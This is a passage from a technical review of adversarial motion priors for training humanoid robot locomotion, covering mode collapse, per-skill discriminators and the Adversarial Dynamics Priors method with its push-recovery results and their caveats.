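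*AMP* also reports that a policy trained on many recordings tends to imitate only a few of them, a fault called mode collapse. The formula for the ideal discriminator gives extra reward for neglected movements, but a policy gets that reward only if it tries them, and a half-finished front flip usually ends in a fall. When Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid on a front flip alone, it learned to shuffle forwards without falling.

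Both problems still concern researchers in 2026. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* lists mode collapse and unstable training as weaknesses of the method. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, addresses them by adding the gradient penalty. *HuMBLE* (2026) notes that the method is sensitive to reward scale, discriminator design and other settings, and instead trains a single walking policy from human motion without a discriminator.

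Other teams still use discriminators but train each one on a different group of recordings. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for walking and running and another for getting up after a fall. During training, a hand-written rule switches between them based on the body's tilt. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) divides 90 clips of people dodging among four discriminators, one each for left, right, forwards and backwards. When the robot has to dodge left, only the discriminator trained on leftward dodges gives the reward, so the policy can't earn it by always jumping right.

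Sorting 90 clips by direction is quick, but it brings back some of the labelling and switching rules that Adversarial Motion Priors was meant to make unnecessary. Sorting hundreds of hours of mixed recordings would be much harder.

### Matching forces as well as poses

A policy can move like a person and still fall when pushed, because recorded poses don't contain the forces that keep a body balanced. Adversarial Dynamics Priors (*ADP*; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the poses given to the discriminator with the speed of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the forces on its feet and whether each foot is touching the ground.

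Lee and colleagues calculated example movements instead of recording them, using a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by two feet. The discriminator compares sequences of eight time steps, which are long enough to include part of a footstep or a recovery.

They tested a simulated Unitree G1 by suddenly changing its speed by 3 metres per second in each of four directions:

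| Reward | Stayed up | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5.5% | 10.5 s |
| Hand-written formula for matching forces and momentum | 14.1% | 9.7 s |
| Adversarial Motion Priors | 73.4% | 4.8 s |
| Adversarial Dynamics Priors | 91.4% | 2.5 s |

The recovery times include a fixed penalty for falls. The hand-written formula used the same examples and physical quantities as Adversarial Dynamics Priors, but scored each attempt by its distance from the examples. The large difference between their results suggests that the discriminator itself helped, not just the extra information about forces.

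The result depended heavily on what the discriminator received. Without the signal for foot contact, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, and without angular momentum it fell to 45.3%. The number of steps mattered just as much:

| Steps compared at once | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 28.1% | 49.2% | 91.4% | 33.6% |

With four or 16 steps instead of eight, the new method would have done worse than Adversarial Motion Priors. Lee and colleagues compared these lengths under the same pushes they used for the main result, so the 91.4% may be somewhat optimistic. A team with a different robot would probably have to search for the best length again.

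The comparison may also underrate Adversarial Motion Priors. To compare the two kinds of input fairly, Lee and colleagues trained it on poses derived from the same simplified model, and they acknowledge that good motion capture might have given better results. They pushed a physical G1 by hand as a demonstration, but did not measure the pushes or count falls. The reward still included hand-written terms to regularise the movement, and the new method does not require the joints to move naturally. Lee and colleagues propose combining it with recorded poses, which would give the designer two sets of inputs to choose and another balance to set.
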